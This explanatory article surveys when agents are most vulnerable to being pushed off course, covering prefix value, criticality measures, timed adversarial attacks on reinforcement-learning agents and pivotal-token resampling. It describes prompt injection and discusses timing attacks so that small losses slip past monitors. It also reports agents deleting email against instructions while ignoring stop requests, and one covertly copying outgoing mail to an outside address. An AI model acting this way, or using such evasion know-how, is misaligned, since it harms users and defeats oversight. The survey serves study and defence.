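# When in a trajectory an agent is most vulnerable to being pushed off course

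## Trajectories, steps, and what makes a moment vulnerable

An AI agent is a program that carries out a task through a series of actions, seeing the result of each before taking the next. The term covers programs that play video games, controllers for robot arms and, more recently, language models that write software, search the web or handle email. Tasks can take anywhere from a handful of actions to hundreds. A mistake that does no harm at one point, because the agent notices it a moment later, can settle the outcome at another. Researchers want to know when mistakes do the most harm, partly to build better agents and partly because the people who supervise agents cannot read everything the agents do.

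Much of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error from a numerical score. At each step, the environment is in some state, the agent picks an action, and the environment returns a new state and a numerical reward. The agent's policy assigns a probability to each available action in every state. A trajectory, or run, is the full sequence of observations and actions on one task. The return is the sum of the rewards from a given moment to the end of the trajectory. Because the policy and often the environment involve chance, the same starting point can lead to many different returns, so theorists work with their average, the expected return.

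Often the reward is simply 1 for success and 0 for anything else. The expected return is then the probability of success, so an agent that wins three games in ten from a given position has an expected return of 0.3 there. *Hierarchical Vision Language Action Model Using Success and Failure Demonstrations* (2025), a paper on robot control, proves this equivalence for a process that stops as soon as it reaches either a goal or a failure. The proof assumes that the present state contains everything about the past that bears on the future. A chess position nearly meets that condition, but a half-finished office task does not, because the agent sees only part of the computer at any time, and what it read forty actions ago may matter as much as what it reads now. For such agents, it makes sense to treat the whole history so far as the state.

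### The loop inside a language-model agent

A language model generates text in tokens, each roughly a short word or a piece of a longer one. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software draws one token, adds it to the text, and repeats. This produces only text, so to make an agent, developers wrap the model in a second program, called a scaffold or harness, which carries out the actions that the text requests. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* briefly defines an agent as a language model using tools in a loop.

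*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes one such loop, used by OpenAI's coding agent Codex. Suppose a user asks Codex to add an architecture diagram to a project's README file. The harness builds a prompt from this request, its standing instructions, a list of available tools and a note of the working directory. The model generates reasoning and then a tool call, here a command that prints the README. The harness runs the command, appends the call and its output to the prompt, and queries the model again. The loop stops when the model produces a message for the user instead of another tool call.

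One pass around this loop is a step. Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026), in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*, list what a step contains: the agent's reasoning, the action it proposes, the action it actually takes, and what comes back from the environment. (Bolin's word "turn" means something larger, the whole stretch from a user's message to the agent's reply, and may hold hundreds of tool calls.) Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, write the trajectory of a run with K steps as one long string:

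C₁ ⊕ G₁ ⊕ R₁ ⊕ G₂ ⊕ R₂ ⊕ … ⊕ G_K ⊕ R_K

Here C₁ is the initial prompt, G is the text the model generates at each step, R is the environment's response, and ⊕ means joining end to end. A prefix is everything in the string up to some chosen point. The user's instructions, the agent's earlier guesses and the contents of a stranger's web page are all part of the same string, and all of them influence every later token.

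In a long run, the string will fill the model's context window, the maximum number of tokens the model can handle in one call. Most harnesses respond with compaction, which replaces the older part of the context with a short summary. The text the agent reads then no longer matches the record of the run, which is why Bjarnason and colleagues restrict their notation to harnesses that only append.

The record also differs from the outcome. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of a booking agent that says in its last message that it has booked the flight. The agent has succeeded only if the airline's database holds a reservation.

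### Why two runs of one task differ

An agent given the same task twice will usually take two different routes, mainly because each token is chosen by a random draw. A setting called temperature controls how often the draw lands on less likely tokens. Even at temperature 0, where the software always takes the most likely token, runs can differ because the computed probabilities vary slightly with rounding, hardware, and how the server batches requests. When two tokens are almost tied, a tiny difference can change which one is chosen. The agent's surroundings also add variation, and *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) lists tool errors, retry policies, timeouts and delays among the sources.

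One changed token alters the probabilities for all the tokens after it. In an example from Bjarnason and colleagues, two runs of a model at temperature 0 on a task in Django, a web framework, were identical for the first 93 tokens. At the 94th, one run's reasoning turned to searching for a particular class, and the other's to checking the source code in general. The first run then searched a single file, put its new code in the wrong place and failed. The second searched the whole directory, found the right place and succeeded.

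Two runs can't establish that the first one went wrong at token 94. They show only where the texts diverged, and the texts of two different runs must diverge somewhere, even if both runs succeed. The agent's chance of success may have barely changed at token 94, and the first run may have had worse luck two steps later. To tell whether the run went wrong at that token, we need to compare the agent's chance of success before and after it.

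### Prefix value

That chance has a name. The prefix value of a point in a run is the probability that the agent succeeds if it continues from there. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, define it as

V(hₜ) = Pr[Y = 1 | hₜ, π, budget B − t]

where hₜ is the history after t steps, π is the agent's policy, Y is 1 for success and 0 for failure, and B is the number of steps allowed in total. Before the first step, V is simply the agent's success rate on the task. After the last, it is 1 or 0. In between, researchers can estimate it by restarting the agent many times from the same point and counting successes.

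In an invented five-step run, a coding agent has to repair a program that shows the wrong time for some users. The agent starts with a 0.60 chance of success.

| Step | What the agent does | Prefix value afterwards | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads the bug report | 0.60 | 0 |
| 2 | Opens a file that turns out to matter little | 0.58 | 0.02 |
| 3 | Concludes that the date parser is at fault (the fault is in the time-zone table) | 0.20 | 0.38 |
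| 4 | Rewrites the date parser | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| 5 | Submits the repair, and the tests fail | 0 | 0.18 |

Someone reading the transcript sees nothing alarming until the failed tests appear at step 5, but most of the loss occurred at step 3. Shen and colleagues call the visible trouble the symptom and the earlier step that produced it the cause. Step 3 is the decisive step, meaning the one with the largest drop. The drops add up to 0.60, the agent's entire starting value, so responsibility can be divided among the steps: 63% for step 3, 30% for step 5, and about 3% each for steps 2 and 4. Step 5 gets a sizeable share because the agent still had some chance after step 4. In 18 out of 100 continuations, it would have tested the rewrite, seen that the bug was still there and looked elsewhere. On another run, a step might raise the value, giving a negative drop that represents a recovery.

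The measure depends on the agent and its step budget. A stronger agent given the same three steps might recover nearly every time, so step 3 would barely lower its value. Harmless but unnecessary actions can also lower the value, because they use up steps. If the environment is deterministic, a drop equals the amount by which the chosen action was worse than the agent's average behaviour at that point (reinforcement learning calls this quantity, with the opposite sign, the advantage). If the environment has randomness of its own, a drop isn't always the agent's fault, because the value can fall when a sound action is followed by a server failure.

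Prefix value also doesn't measure how much depends on the next choice. An agent with a value of 0.5 may face a coin toss that no action can influence, or it may have two actions, one that guarantees success and one that guarantees failure. Only the second case is a critical state, and telling the two apart requires a separate value for each action.

### Three ways of going off course

In the invented run, the agent had the information it needed and drew the wrong conclusion without any interference. Errors of this kind can happen at any step and may stay hidden for a long time. Huo and colleagues describe an agent that misunderstands the user's instruction in its first step and builds on the misunderstanding until it gets stuck in an endless loop.

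An outsider can also push the agent off course. Attackers usually target language-model agents with prompt injection. They plant an instruction in a web page, email or file that the agent is likely to read, hoping the agent will follow it as though it came from the user. Attackers of game-playing agents instead alter what the agent observes. Prompt injection can happen only at steps where the agent reads text that other people can write.

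An agent can also go off course when it loses information it needs. In February 2026 Summer Yue, who directs alignment and safety research for superintelligence at Meta, lost control of an agent called OpenClaw that she had connected to her email (Fortune, 2026). According to her explanation on the programmer Simon Willison's weblog, she had told the agent to suggest what to archive or delete and "don't action until I tell you to". This had worked on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction. The instruction was lost, and the agent began deleting. Anthropic's engineers warn that the summary produced by compaction may drop details whose importance becomes clear only later. Compaction doesn't explain the whole episode, however, because the agent kept deleting even as Yue sent several messages telling it to stop.

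These categories can be hard to tell apart from the timing alone. Cornelißen (2026), in *Agent baut nach Compaction heimliche Mail-Kopie*, reports on an incident that OpenAI disclosed in November 2026, in which an internal research model in a training run was asked to write a document about health and fitness priorities. Midway, the harness compacted the agent's context. The summary was accurate and still described the fitness document, yet the agent started looking for a script about vehicle costs that nobody had mentioned. When it couldn't find the script, it assumed that a colleague had rebuilt the environment and wrote scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an outside address. The scripts never ran. Like Yue's agent, this one changed course right after a compaction, but here the summary had lost nothing essential, so the error came from the agent. A more careful summary might have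 saved Yue's inbox, but it is hard to see how one would have helped in this case.

Both incidents also show why success must be defined carefully. If success means only a tidy inbox, Yue's agent was doing well. Prefix value reflects the damage only if success also requires the agent to delete nothing without permission.

### The expected damage of a disturbance

How much harm should one expect from a disturbance at a particular step, say a planted instruction in a web page? For harm to follow, the disturbance has to reach the agent, the agent has to give way to it, and giving way has to cost something. So:

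expected damage = exposure × susceptibility × loss of prefix value if diverted

Exposure is the probability that a disturbance placed at a given step reaches the agent. Susceptibility is the probability that the disturbance diverts the agent if it reaches it. The loss is the prefix value without the diversion minus the prefix value after it. This breakdown is a simple application of conditional probability, not a published theory of how agents fail. It assumes that a disturbance the agent resists causes no loss, which is a simplification, since resisting can use up steps.

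The step where an agent is easiest to divert may not be the one with the largest expected damage. Suppose, again with invented figures, that early in a run the agent opens a page it consults in nearly every run, so exposure is 0.9. It resists most planted instructions there, so susceptibility is 0.1, but a diversion would lose half a unit of prefix value. The expected damage is 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.045. At a later step, the agent opens an attachment it seldom needs. Exposure is 0.2, susceptibility is 0.6 and the loss is 0.3, so the expected damage is 0.2 × 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.036. This is lower than at the earlier step, even though the agent is six times as susceptible.

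The ranking depends on who controls the exposure. If an attacker could guarantee that the agent reads the planted text, the figures would be 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 at the earlier step and 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18 at the later one, so the attacker would choose the later step. With the other original figures unchanged, exposure at the later step would need to rise only from 0.2 to 0.25 for the two steps to tie.

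The same accounting applies to lost information, where exposure is the probability that the summary drops the instruction. Yue's small inbox never triggered a compaction, so by this account her successful trials had zero exposure, and she could learn nothing from them about the other two factors. When the error is the agent's own, no outside disturbance is involved, so the first two factors merge into one, the probability of making the error at that step.

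An agent cannot lose more prefix value than it has. After step 4 of the time-zone repair, a diversion could lower that value by at most 0.18. In a run that is going well, prefix value rises towards the end, so a late disturbance could turn near-certain success into failure. This limit applies only to task success. An agent with no chance left of finishing its task can still cause other harm, such as deleting someone's email.

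Experiments that insert or remove text at chosen steps mostly measure susceptibility, because they guarantee the disturbance and so set exposure to 1. Only records of ordinary use can show how often the disturbance would normally occur. Resampling and restarts measure the loss of prefix value, while success rates by task length and annotated failures reflect all the factors at once.

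## Critical states in reinforcement learning: formal measures and timed attacks

Identifying a critical state requires a separate value for each action, so prefix value alone is not enough. Reinforcement learning has long had such values, and researchers have used them to define critical states and to work out when an attacker should strike.

### Action values

The action value Q(s,a) is the expected return if the agent takes action a in state s and follows its usual policy from then on. Schott, Delas and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training*, write π(a|s) for the probability that the agent picks a in s, and V(s) for the expected return before it picks. V(s) is then the average of the action values, weighted by how likely each action is:

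V(s) = Σₐ π(a|s) Q(s,a)

When only success earns a reward, V(s) is the prefix value, and the expected drop from taking a is V(s) − Q(s,a).

Researchers often illustrate this with the Atari game Pong, in which each player moves a paddle up or down to return a ball. While the ball is far away, the action values are nearly equal, because the agent has time to correct a wrong move. When the ball is about to arrive, a wrong move loses the point.

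### Measuring how much a state matters

The simplest criticality score for a state is the gap between its best and worst action values. *Know your Trajectory* (2025) treats this as the classic measure but argues that it can mislead. The gap can be large because of one terrible action, even when several other actions are good and the agent divides its choices among them. The paper considers such a state less critical than one where a single action is far better than all the others.

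Variance takes every action into account. Suppose an agent's eventual return is uncertain. Part of the uncertainty disappears once the agent chooses an action, and the rest comes from later choices and from chance. Karino, Ohmura and Kuniyoshi (2020), in *Identifying Critical States by the Action-Based Variance of Expected Return*, define the importance of a state as the part that disappears, and show that it equals the variance of Q over the actions:

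importance(s) = Varₐ[Q(s,a)]

They count all actions as equally likely, however rarely the agent would take some of them, and call the top tenth of states critical. (A quota like this will always find critical states, even in a task where no choice matters much.)

They tried the measure in a maze of 121 cells, where a column of cliffs with one gap in the middle separated the start from the goal. The cell in the gap scored highest. They then made a learning program stick to its best-known action 95% of the time in critical states and experiment more freely elsewhere. The median number of steps it needed to learn the shortest path fell from 22,815 to 6,450. The comparison program experimented about as much overall, so most of the gain must have come from where the program experimented. In Breakout, another Atari game played with a paddle and ball, states stopped being critical shortly before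 the ball arrived, once the paddle was sure to hit it.

The word "criticality" comes from work on human teachers. In *The Concept of Criticality in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Spielberg and Azaria had in mind a driving instructor who tells a student to watch out without saying what to do. They scored each state from 0 to 1, in proportion to the variance of the action values under the best possible policy. Their *Criticality-Based Varying Step-Number Algorithm for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) drops the best policy from the definition, because a human teacher often doesn't know it, and defines criticality as any measure from 0 to 1 of how much the expected return varies with the action.

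Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, instead asked how much an agent would lose by acting at random. They called a state critical if the best action value exceeds the plain average of all the action values by more than some threshold. They also proposed using the entropy of the policy, which doesn't require action values. Entropy is zero when the agent is certain to take one action and highest when all actions are equally likely, so low entropy marks a critical state. This works only if the agent has a reason to act randomly when its choice of action doesn't matter, so they rewarded randomness during training. Even then, they found the measure based on action values more reliable.

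All these measures concern a single choice. A Pong player who moves the wrong way once can usually recover, but may not after doing so six times in a row. In *Criticality and Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning*, Grushin, Woods and colleagues (2024) therefore define "true criticality" as the expected loss of return when random actions replace the agent's own for n consecutive steps. To estimate it, they run a game to the chosen moment, let the agent finish normally and record the score. Then they return to the same moment many times, force n random actions each time before letting the agent resume, and average the difference in score. The result is in the game's own units, so anyone who knows the game can interpret it. But the method needs a simulator that can return to the same moment repeatedly, and it is usually too slow to use while the agent is running.

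### Two states that the measures rank differently

This invented example has two states with three actions each. In state 1 the action values are 10, 9 and −50, and the agent takes these actions with probabilities 0.7, 0.299 and 0.001. In state 2 the values are 10, 0 and 0, and the probabilities are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2.

| Measure | State 1 | State 2 | Which is more critical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best minus worst action value | 60 | 10 | State 1 |
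| Variance of Q, all actions equally likely | 787 | 22 | State 1 |
| Best minus average action value | 20.3 | 6.7 | State 1 |
| Entropy (lower is more critical) | 0.62 | 0.95 | State 1 |
| Variance of Q, weighted by the agent's probabilities | 3.8 | 24 | State 2 |
| Expected loss compared with the best action | 0.359 | 4 | State 2 |

The last row is the sum, over the inferior actions, of the loss from each action times the probability that the agent takes it. This gives 0.299 × 1 + 0.001 × 60 = 0.359 in state 1 and 0.4 × 10 = 4 in state 2. State 2 has the higher expected loss, even though its stakes are lower, because the agent chooses wrongly there four times in ten and almost never takes the disastrous action in state 1.

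Spielberg and Azaria give a real-life example of the same problem. A car on a straight, empty road seems safe, but a sudden sharp turn would send it into a wall. This state is highly critical when measured by the gap between the best and worst actions. The variance might still be low, because most actions, such as speeding up a little or turning slightly, change nothing. Spielberg and Azaria suggest weighting each action by the probability that the agent will take it, which they think may be closer to what people mean by a critical state. The sharp turn would then hardly count for a competent driver, who is very unlikely to make it.

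With this weighting, criticality depends on the agent as well as the state. In the paper's example, a chance to shoot from long range matters more for a professional basketball player than for a novice, who will probably miss anyway.

Each ranking of the two invented states suits a different risk. An attacker who can force the agent to take any action can do more damage in state 1, because the agent stands to lose about 60 points there and only 6 in state 2. If nobody interferes, the agent will lose more through its own mistakes in state 2. In the formula for expected damage, the gap is roughly the loss if something diverts the agent, and the expected loss also includes how often the agent goes wrong by itself. A supervisor therefore has to decide whether the main worry is tampering or error before choosing which states to watch.

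### When the agent is wrong about what matters

In practice, action values are the agent's learned estimates, so an agent that misunderstands its task will also misjudge which states are critical. Huang and colleagues therefore reasoned that people would know better when to trust an agent if they could see which states it treats as critical and what it does in them. For example, someone considering a self-driving car might notice that the states it treats as critical don't include pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.

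In their first study, 72 people recruited online saw sets of critical Pong states, some containing a deliberate mistake. People trusted the agent much less when it made a wrong move in a critical state. When the set left out a critical state, or included a harmless one, their stated trust did not fall significantly. Omissions are hard to spot and are the more dangerous error, because the agent fails to identify a state where its choice of action matters.

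The second study had 60 participants and two driving programs of similar overall quality, one crashing about every 700 steps and the other about every 640. The worse program failed in some simple traffic situations that the better one could handle. Participants saw either ten critical states for each program, a minute of ordinary driving, or a random selection of states, then said how likely they would be to take control in various situations. Only those who saw the critical states were significantly more likely to take control from the worse program (p = 0.001). They also rated the better program as more trustworthy, but not significantly so. The study therefore gives some support to showing people critical states, at least in a simple simulator where they can judge good driving for themselves.

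### Critical states in language-model agents

Most of this early work concerned games and simulated vehicles. In *CARL* (2025), Shen, Zhang and colleagues applied the idea to a language model that answers questions by searching the web. For each of 294 states from 70 tasks, they had the model generate its next action several times. They then continued each run with the most likely token at every point, so that any difference in outcome came from that one action. They measured a state's criticality by the standard deviation of the final reward.

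In more than half of the states, changing the action had almost no effect on the outcome. In about a tenth, the standard deviation was above 0.4. If the reward is either 0 or 1, this means that between 20% and 80% of the alternative actions led to success. Shen, Zhang and colleagues then trained the model only on actions from states that seemed critical. It was more accurate than a model trained with a standard method, even though it was updated on 72% fewer actions.

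To find these states with little computation, they used entropy. High entropy marked the critical states in their data (p = 0.002), whereas Huang and colleagues had looked for low entropy. The two findings are compatible. Huang and colleagues had trained their agents to act randomly wherever the choice was unimportant, so low entropy in those agents indicated that the choice mattered. The search agent had no such training, so its high entropy was more likely to mean that it faced a hard decision.

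*CARL*'s criticality measure also favours high-entropy states. It takes the alternative actions from the model, so if the model always produces the same action, the outcome cannot vary and the state scores zero, even if that action is a serious mistake. State 1 in the table would score low for the same reason. Entropy is useful for finding choices the agent is unsure about, but it misses mistakes the agent makes confidently.

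A newer definition is meant to make critical states easier to train on. *Critical-State RL* (2026), which deals with language models that use tools over many turns, treats a critical state as a type of situation that can recur in different runs. For example, a function the model needs may be missing, and the model has to hold off and then recover. The definition requires that a signal of how the model handled the situation be available within a few turns. Without this time limit, every state would meet the requirement, because the final result of the run could serve as the signal.

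### Attacking at chosen moments

If a few states decide the outcome, an attacker should need to interfere only in those. Early attacks on game-playing agents instead altered every frame the agent saw. They used adversarial examples, which are images altered too slightly for a person to notice but enough to make a neural network produce the wrong output.

Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017), in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, asked how few frames would be enough. They stated the attacker's problem as an optimisation. For a game of L steps, choose the switches b₁, …, b_L and the alterations δ₁, …, δ_L so as to

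minimise the agent's expected return R₁(s̄₁, …, s̄_L)

subject to s̄ₜ = sₜ + bₜδₜ, each bₜ being 0 or 1, and Σₜ bₜ ≤ Γ

Here sₜ is the true image at step t, and s̄ₜ is the image the agent receives. The attacker adds the alteration when bₜ is 1 and leaves the image unchanged when it is 0. Γ is the largest number of steps the attacker may alter. Solving this exactly is impractical for all but very short games, because there are 2^L ways to choose the values of bₜ over L steps, which is more than 10³⁰ for 100 steps. Each altered frame also changes what the agent will see afterwards.

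So they used a shortcut, which was to attack when the agent has a strong preference among its actions. Their score is the probability of the agent's favourite action minus that of its least favourite:

c(s) = maxₐ π(a|s) − minₐ π(a|s)

The attacker alters the image whenever c(s) reaches a threshold β, so that the agent takes the action it ranks lowest. In one Pong game, altering the image at step 84, when the ball was about to arrive, made the agent move down instead of up and miss. Altering it at step 25, when the ball was far away, had no effect on the score.

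Lin and colleagues tested the attack on five Atari games: Pong, Ms. Pac-Man, Seaquest, Q\*bert and Chopper Command. They trained agents with the algorithms A3C, which learns action probabilities directly, and DQN, which learns action values that they then converted into probabilities. On average, attacking 25% of the steps lowered the agents' scores as much as attacking every step. This shows that most of the alterations in the older attack were unnecessary. It doesn't show that the new attack chose its steps well, because they didn't compare it with attacking a random quarter of the steps.

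Kos and Song (2017), in *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies*, came closer to such a comparison. They attacked an A3C agent playing Pong whenever its estimate of V(s) rose above 1.4, reasoning that a high value meant it was about to score. This took about 120 alterations per game and did much more damage than altering every tenth frame, which took about 125.

Timing probably explains only part of the difference. The agent's value estimate may well stay above the threshold for several frames in a row, whereas altering every tenth frame always left the agent nine frames to recover. Randomly timed bursts of the same length would have been a fairer comparison. A high V(s) also shows only that the agent has much to lose, and it can be high even when the next action makes no difference.

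### Planning the moment, or learning it

Both of these rules use only the present state. In *Stealthy and Efficient Adversarial Attacks against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2020) trained a model to predict how the game would continue. At each step, the attacker uses this model to predict where every possible short sequence of wrong actions would leave the agent a few steps later, and compares each outcome with where the agent would otherwise be. It attacks if the difference is large enough.

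In the driving simulator TORCS, the measure of danger was the car's distance from the centre of the road. At each step, the attacker tried 200 steering angles in the predictive model and looked three steps ahead. Attacking a single step was usually enough to cause a crash or loss of control.

This method requires the attacker to know what counts as danger in each game. As an alternative, they trained a second agent, the antagonist, whose reward is the negative of the victim's. It learns by trial and error when to attack and which wrong action to induce, within a fixed limit on the number of attacks. The table shows how many steps each method had to attack for a similar effect.

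| Game | Preference score of Lin and colleagues | Planned timing | Learned timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 6 | 2 | 3 |
| Breakout | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| TORCS | about 80 | 1 | – |

The antagonist also needed one to five steps to bring down four simulated robots, including a one-legged hopper. The preference score does not apply to these robots because their actions are continuous.

These counts depend on how much harm one mistake does in each game. In TORCS, one crash ends the run. In Pong, attacking two steps is enough to make the agent miss the ball, but the agent loses only one point, and a game goes to 21. To make a strong agent lose every point, an attacker would need to alter at least 42 frames, which is not far from Kos and Song's 120.

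The large difference in TORCS comes from the timing of the attacks. The planned attack concentrated on steps 105 to 135, when the car was approaching a corner and was unstable. The preference score was high at steps 65 to 95, when the car was on a straight road. Sun and colleagues explain that the agent earns a lot of reward on the straight, so it strongly prefers to keep driving as it is, although a single mistake there does little harm. The score therefore identified the moments when the agent was most confident, which in this game were not the dangerous ones.

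The two states in the earlier table show how unreliable the score can be. For an A3C agent, which provides action probabilities directly, the score is 0.70 in state 1 and 0.40 in state 2, so the attacker would prefer state 1. For a DQN agent, Lin and colleagues convert action values into probabilities with the softmax function, which makes each probability proportional to e raised to the action value. The score is then 0.73 in state 1 and almost exactly 1 in state 2, which reverses the order. After the conversion, actions worth −50 and 0 both have a probability close to zero, so the score barely reflects the large difference between them. The score also depends on the scale of the rewards. Two actions worth 2 and 1 give a score of 0.46, but multiplying all the rewards in the game by ten raises it above 0.99 without changing what the agent should do.

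Later attackers have mostly relied on learning or prediction. In *Deep-Attack over the Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Pan and Cambria (2022) trained an attacker whose reward rose with the damage it did and the share of its attacks that succeeded, and fell with the share of steps it attacked. They compared three attacks on a Pong agent that normally won by about 18 points. The agent lost by 9.4 points under an attack on 56% of steps, by 8.7 under one on 15%, and by 11.4 under one on only 4%. But the timing the attacker learned was specific to the game. On their combined measure of damage and restraint, an attacker trained on Seaquest scored 0.81 in that game and 0.04 in Pong.

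Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Wolfpack Adversarial Attack for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, extended timed attacks to teams of agents in the strategy game StarCraft II. The attacker forces one agent to take a bad action, then disrupts the teammates most likely to help it over the next three steps. A predictive model picks the starting moment at which the four steps together should reduce the team's value the most. An ordinary team won 98.7% of its games without interference, 78.6% under random attacks and 39.4% under the full attack. The random attacks used random targets and actions as well as random timing, so timing accounts for only part of this difference. In a separate test on two maps, randomizing only the starting moment made the attack weaker.

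Teams trained against the attack won 93.4% of their games under the same attack. Training worked best when the practice attacks favoured the most critical steps but also came at other times. It worked less well when the attacks were spread almost evenly. It also worked less well when almost all of them came at the most critical steps, because the teams then coped badly with attacks at other times.

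In the most recent work, *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning*, He, Yu and colleagues (2026) argue that earlier attack methods took too little account of previous alterations when computing each new one. Their method generates the alterations as a connected sequence, and it equals or beats the main alternatives on Atari games, simulated robots and a football game.

### Attacking when little is at stake

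Lin and colleagues wanted to attack few steps partly to avoid detection. Li and colleagues say, without giving an example, that some attackers try to avoid detection by striking only when the variance of the action values is low, which is the reverse of what Lin and colleagues recommend. If all the actions are about equally good, an odd choice won't look like a mistake and the score won't suddenly fall. A smaller alteration should also be enough to change the agent's choice when it has no strong preference.

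Such attacks, however, do little harm. A standard result in reinforcement learning is that the total expected damage equals the sum of V(s) − Q(s,a) over the attacked steps. If every action in a state has the same value, forcing one of them does no damage, however often the attacker does it. The strategy therefore works only if each attacked step does a little damage. Fifty steps that each do 0.01 of damage add up to 0.5, as much as one successful attack at a critical moment, but a monitor that looks for large losses at single steps would not detect them.

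An attacker can also exploit errors in the agent's estimates. If the agent wrongly believes that its choice doesn't matter, the estimated variance will be low even though the stakes are high. An attack at that moment would be damaging and hard to notice, because a supervisor who relied on the agent's estimates would not be watching. An attacker who knows which moments the supervisor monitors has a further reason to choose others.

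### How far the results carry over

Most of these attacks relied on detailed knowledge of the target agent. Lin and colleagues used the agent's action probabilities, Kos and Song used its value estimates, and both groups used the inner workings of its network to compute the alterations. Sun and colleagues needed about 20 million frames of recorded play to train their predictive models. Someone attacking a deployed agent will rarely have all of this, though a company testing its own agent might.

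The attackers could also alter any frame they liked, so exposure was 1, and their alterations nearly always worked. In the three Pong attacks that Li and colleagues compare, 98% to 100% of the attacks changed the agent's action. Because exposure and susceptibility were both close to 1, these experiments measure almost only the third factor in expected damage, the value lost if the agent is diverted. They can't show whether agents are easier to mislead at some moments than at others. Differences in exposure and susceptibility may matter more than the stakes for a language-model agent, because an attacker who plants text in a web page can't choose when the agent will read it or be sure that the agent will obey. The planted text also stays in the agent's context, whereas an altered frame in a game is soon gone.

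Successful attacks also don't prove that the other moments are safe. Grushin and colleagues point out that testing a measure this way exposes false alarms but tends to miss critical states that the measure fails to flag. If an attacker strikes wherever the score is high and the agent loses, the high-scoring states do matter, but some low-scoring states may be just as important.

Grushin and colleagues check an easily computed score, taken from Lin and colleagues, against the damage that random actions actually cause. They use the relationship between the two to calculate a safety margin for each moment, which is the number of random actions the agent could take with high confidence that its expected loss would stay within a chosen limit. In the Atari game Beamrider, 47% of an agent's losses fell within the 5% of moments with the smallest margins. So even a flawed measure of confidence can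 be a useful guide to where an agent will fail, provided that someone has first measured how well it predicts damage in that game. Grushin and colleagues suggest that supervising those moments could prevent about half of the losses. That would require the supervisor to know a better action each time, which their experiment did not test.

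## Resampling experiments on tokens and sentences in a model's answer

Grushin and colleagues needed a simulator that could return to the same moment of a game many times. Experiments on a language model that is only answering a question don't need one, because the state is just the text so far. An experimenter can cut an answer off at any point and have the model finish it many times, given the question and the text before the cut. This procedure, called resampling, estimates the prefix value at the cut.

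### Pivotal Token Search

Microsoft used resampling to train Phi-4, a language model with 14 billion parameters. *Phi-4 Technical Report* (Abdin, Eldan and colleagues, 2024) observes that a correct answer often depends on a few tokens, which it calls pivotal. In one example, the researchers sampled 529 continuations after each token of an answer by OpenAI's GPT-4o to a competition maths problem, to estimate its chance of success. The chance was 0.31 at the start. Success became likely when the model wrote "negative", although it had favoured "product". A later token, which the model had given a probability of only 0.12, lowered the chance of success. Many other tokens were just as improbable but made little difference.

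Sampling hundreds of continuations after every token takes a lot of compute, so Abdin and colleagues devised a search that skips most tokens. It starts with a complete answer to a question whose solution is known. The search estimates the chance of success at the beginning and end of a stretch of text, checking each continuation with an answer key or software tests. If the two estimates differ by less than a chosen threshold, it discards the stretch. Otherwise it cuts the stretch in half, estimates success at the midpoint, and repeats the process on each half. Any single token that changes the estimate by at least the threshold is pivotal.

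An invented example uses a stretch of eight tokens from a longer answer and a threshold of 0.2. The chance of success is 0.50 at the start, 0.48 after token 4, 0.46 after token 6, 0.14 after token 7 and 0.15 after token 8.

| Tokens | Success before | Success after | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–8 | 0.50 | 0.15 | −0.35 | Split |
| 1–4 | 0.50 | 0.48 | −0.02 | Discard |
| 5–8 | 0.48 | 0.15 | −0.33 | Split |
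| 5–6 | 0.48 | 0.46 | −0.02 | Discard |
| 7–8 | 0.46 | 0.15 | −0.31 | Split |
| 7 | 0.46 | 0.14 | −0.32 | Keep as pivotal |
| 8 | 0.14 | 0.15 | +0.01 | Discard |

The search needed five estimates here, while checking every token would have taken nine. The difference grows with length, and 12 estimates are enough for a stretch of 1,024 tokens with one sharp change.

The search can also miss pivotal tokens. Suppose token 2 lowered the chance of success from 0.50 to 0.20, and token 3 raised it back to 0.48. Both tokens are pivotal, but the search compares only the values before token 1 and after token 4, finds a difference of 0.02 and discards all four. Abdin and colleagues state that the search is guaranteed to find every pivotal token only if the chance of success moves in nearly one direction throughout the answer. This is a serious gap for finding vulnerable moments, since an answer that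 nearly failed and then recovered must have contained one. The search also finds nothing if the chance of success declines gradually. If it falls from 0.50 to 0.15 in eight equal steps, no single token changes it by as much as 0.05.

They also state that whatever the search finds is pivotal, but this is true only if the estimates are accurate. With 30 continuations per point and a true success rate of 0.5 at both points, the two estimates will differ by 0.2 or more about 15% of the time by chance. With 100 continuations per point, this happens less than 1% of the time.

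Abdin and colleagues searched for pivotal tokens only in questions that the model answered correctly between 20% and 80% of the time. Pivotal tokens are rare when a question is very easy or very hard, so searching those questions would waste computation. The results therefore cover only questions that the model sometimes gets right and sometimes gets wrong, and can't show how often a normally reliable model generates a token that leads to a wrong answer.

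They used the pivotal tokens for direct preference optimization, which trains a model to make one text more likely and another less likely. Each example contained the question, the answer up to the pivotal token, and two possible next tokens, one that raised the chance of success and one that lowered it. If they had used GPT-4o's whole answer as the preferred text, training would also have rewarded the risky token, and rewarded it strongly because it was improbable. They built about 133,000 examples from multiple-choice questions, 77,000 from maths and 38,000 from programming.

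After this training, Phi-4's score rose from 47.3 to 53.6 on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and from 77.1 to 80.5 on the MATH benchmark. Its score fell from 66.2 to 63.0 on a test of following precise instructions. The comparison doesn't include a model trained on pairs built at randomly chosen tokens, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from finding the right tokens.

Many of the pivotal tokens were not mistakes. In one example, the model could clear the fractions in an equation either by cross-multiplying or by multiplying both sides by each denominator in turn. Both methods are valid, but this model was more likely to succeed by cross-multiplying. Someone looking for the error in a failed answer would have no reason to mark the sentence where the model chose the other method.

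### How often answers fork

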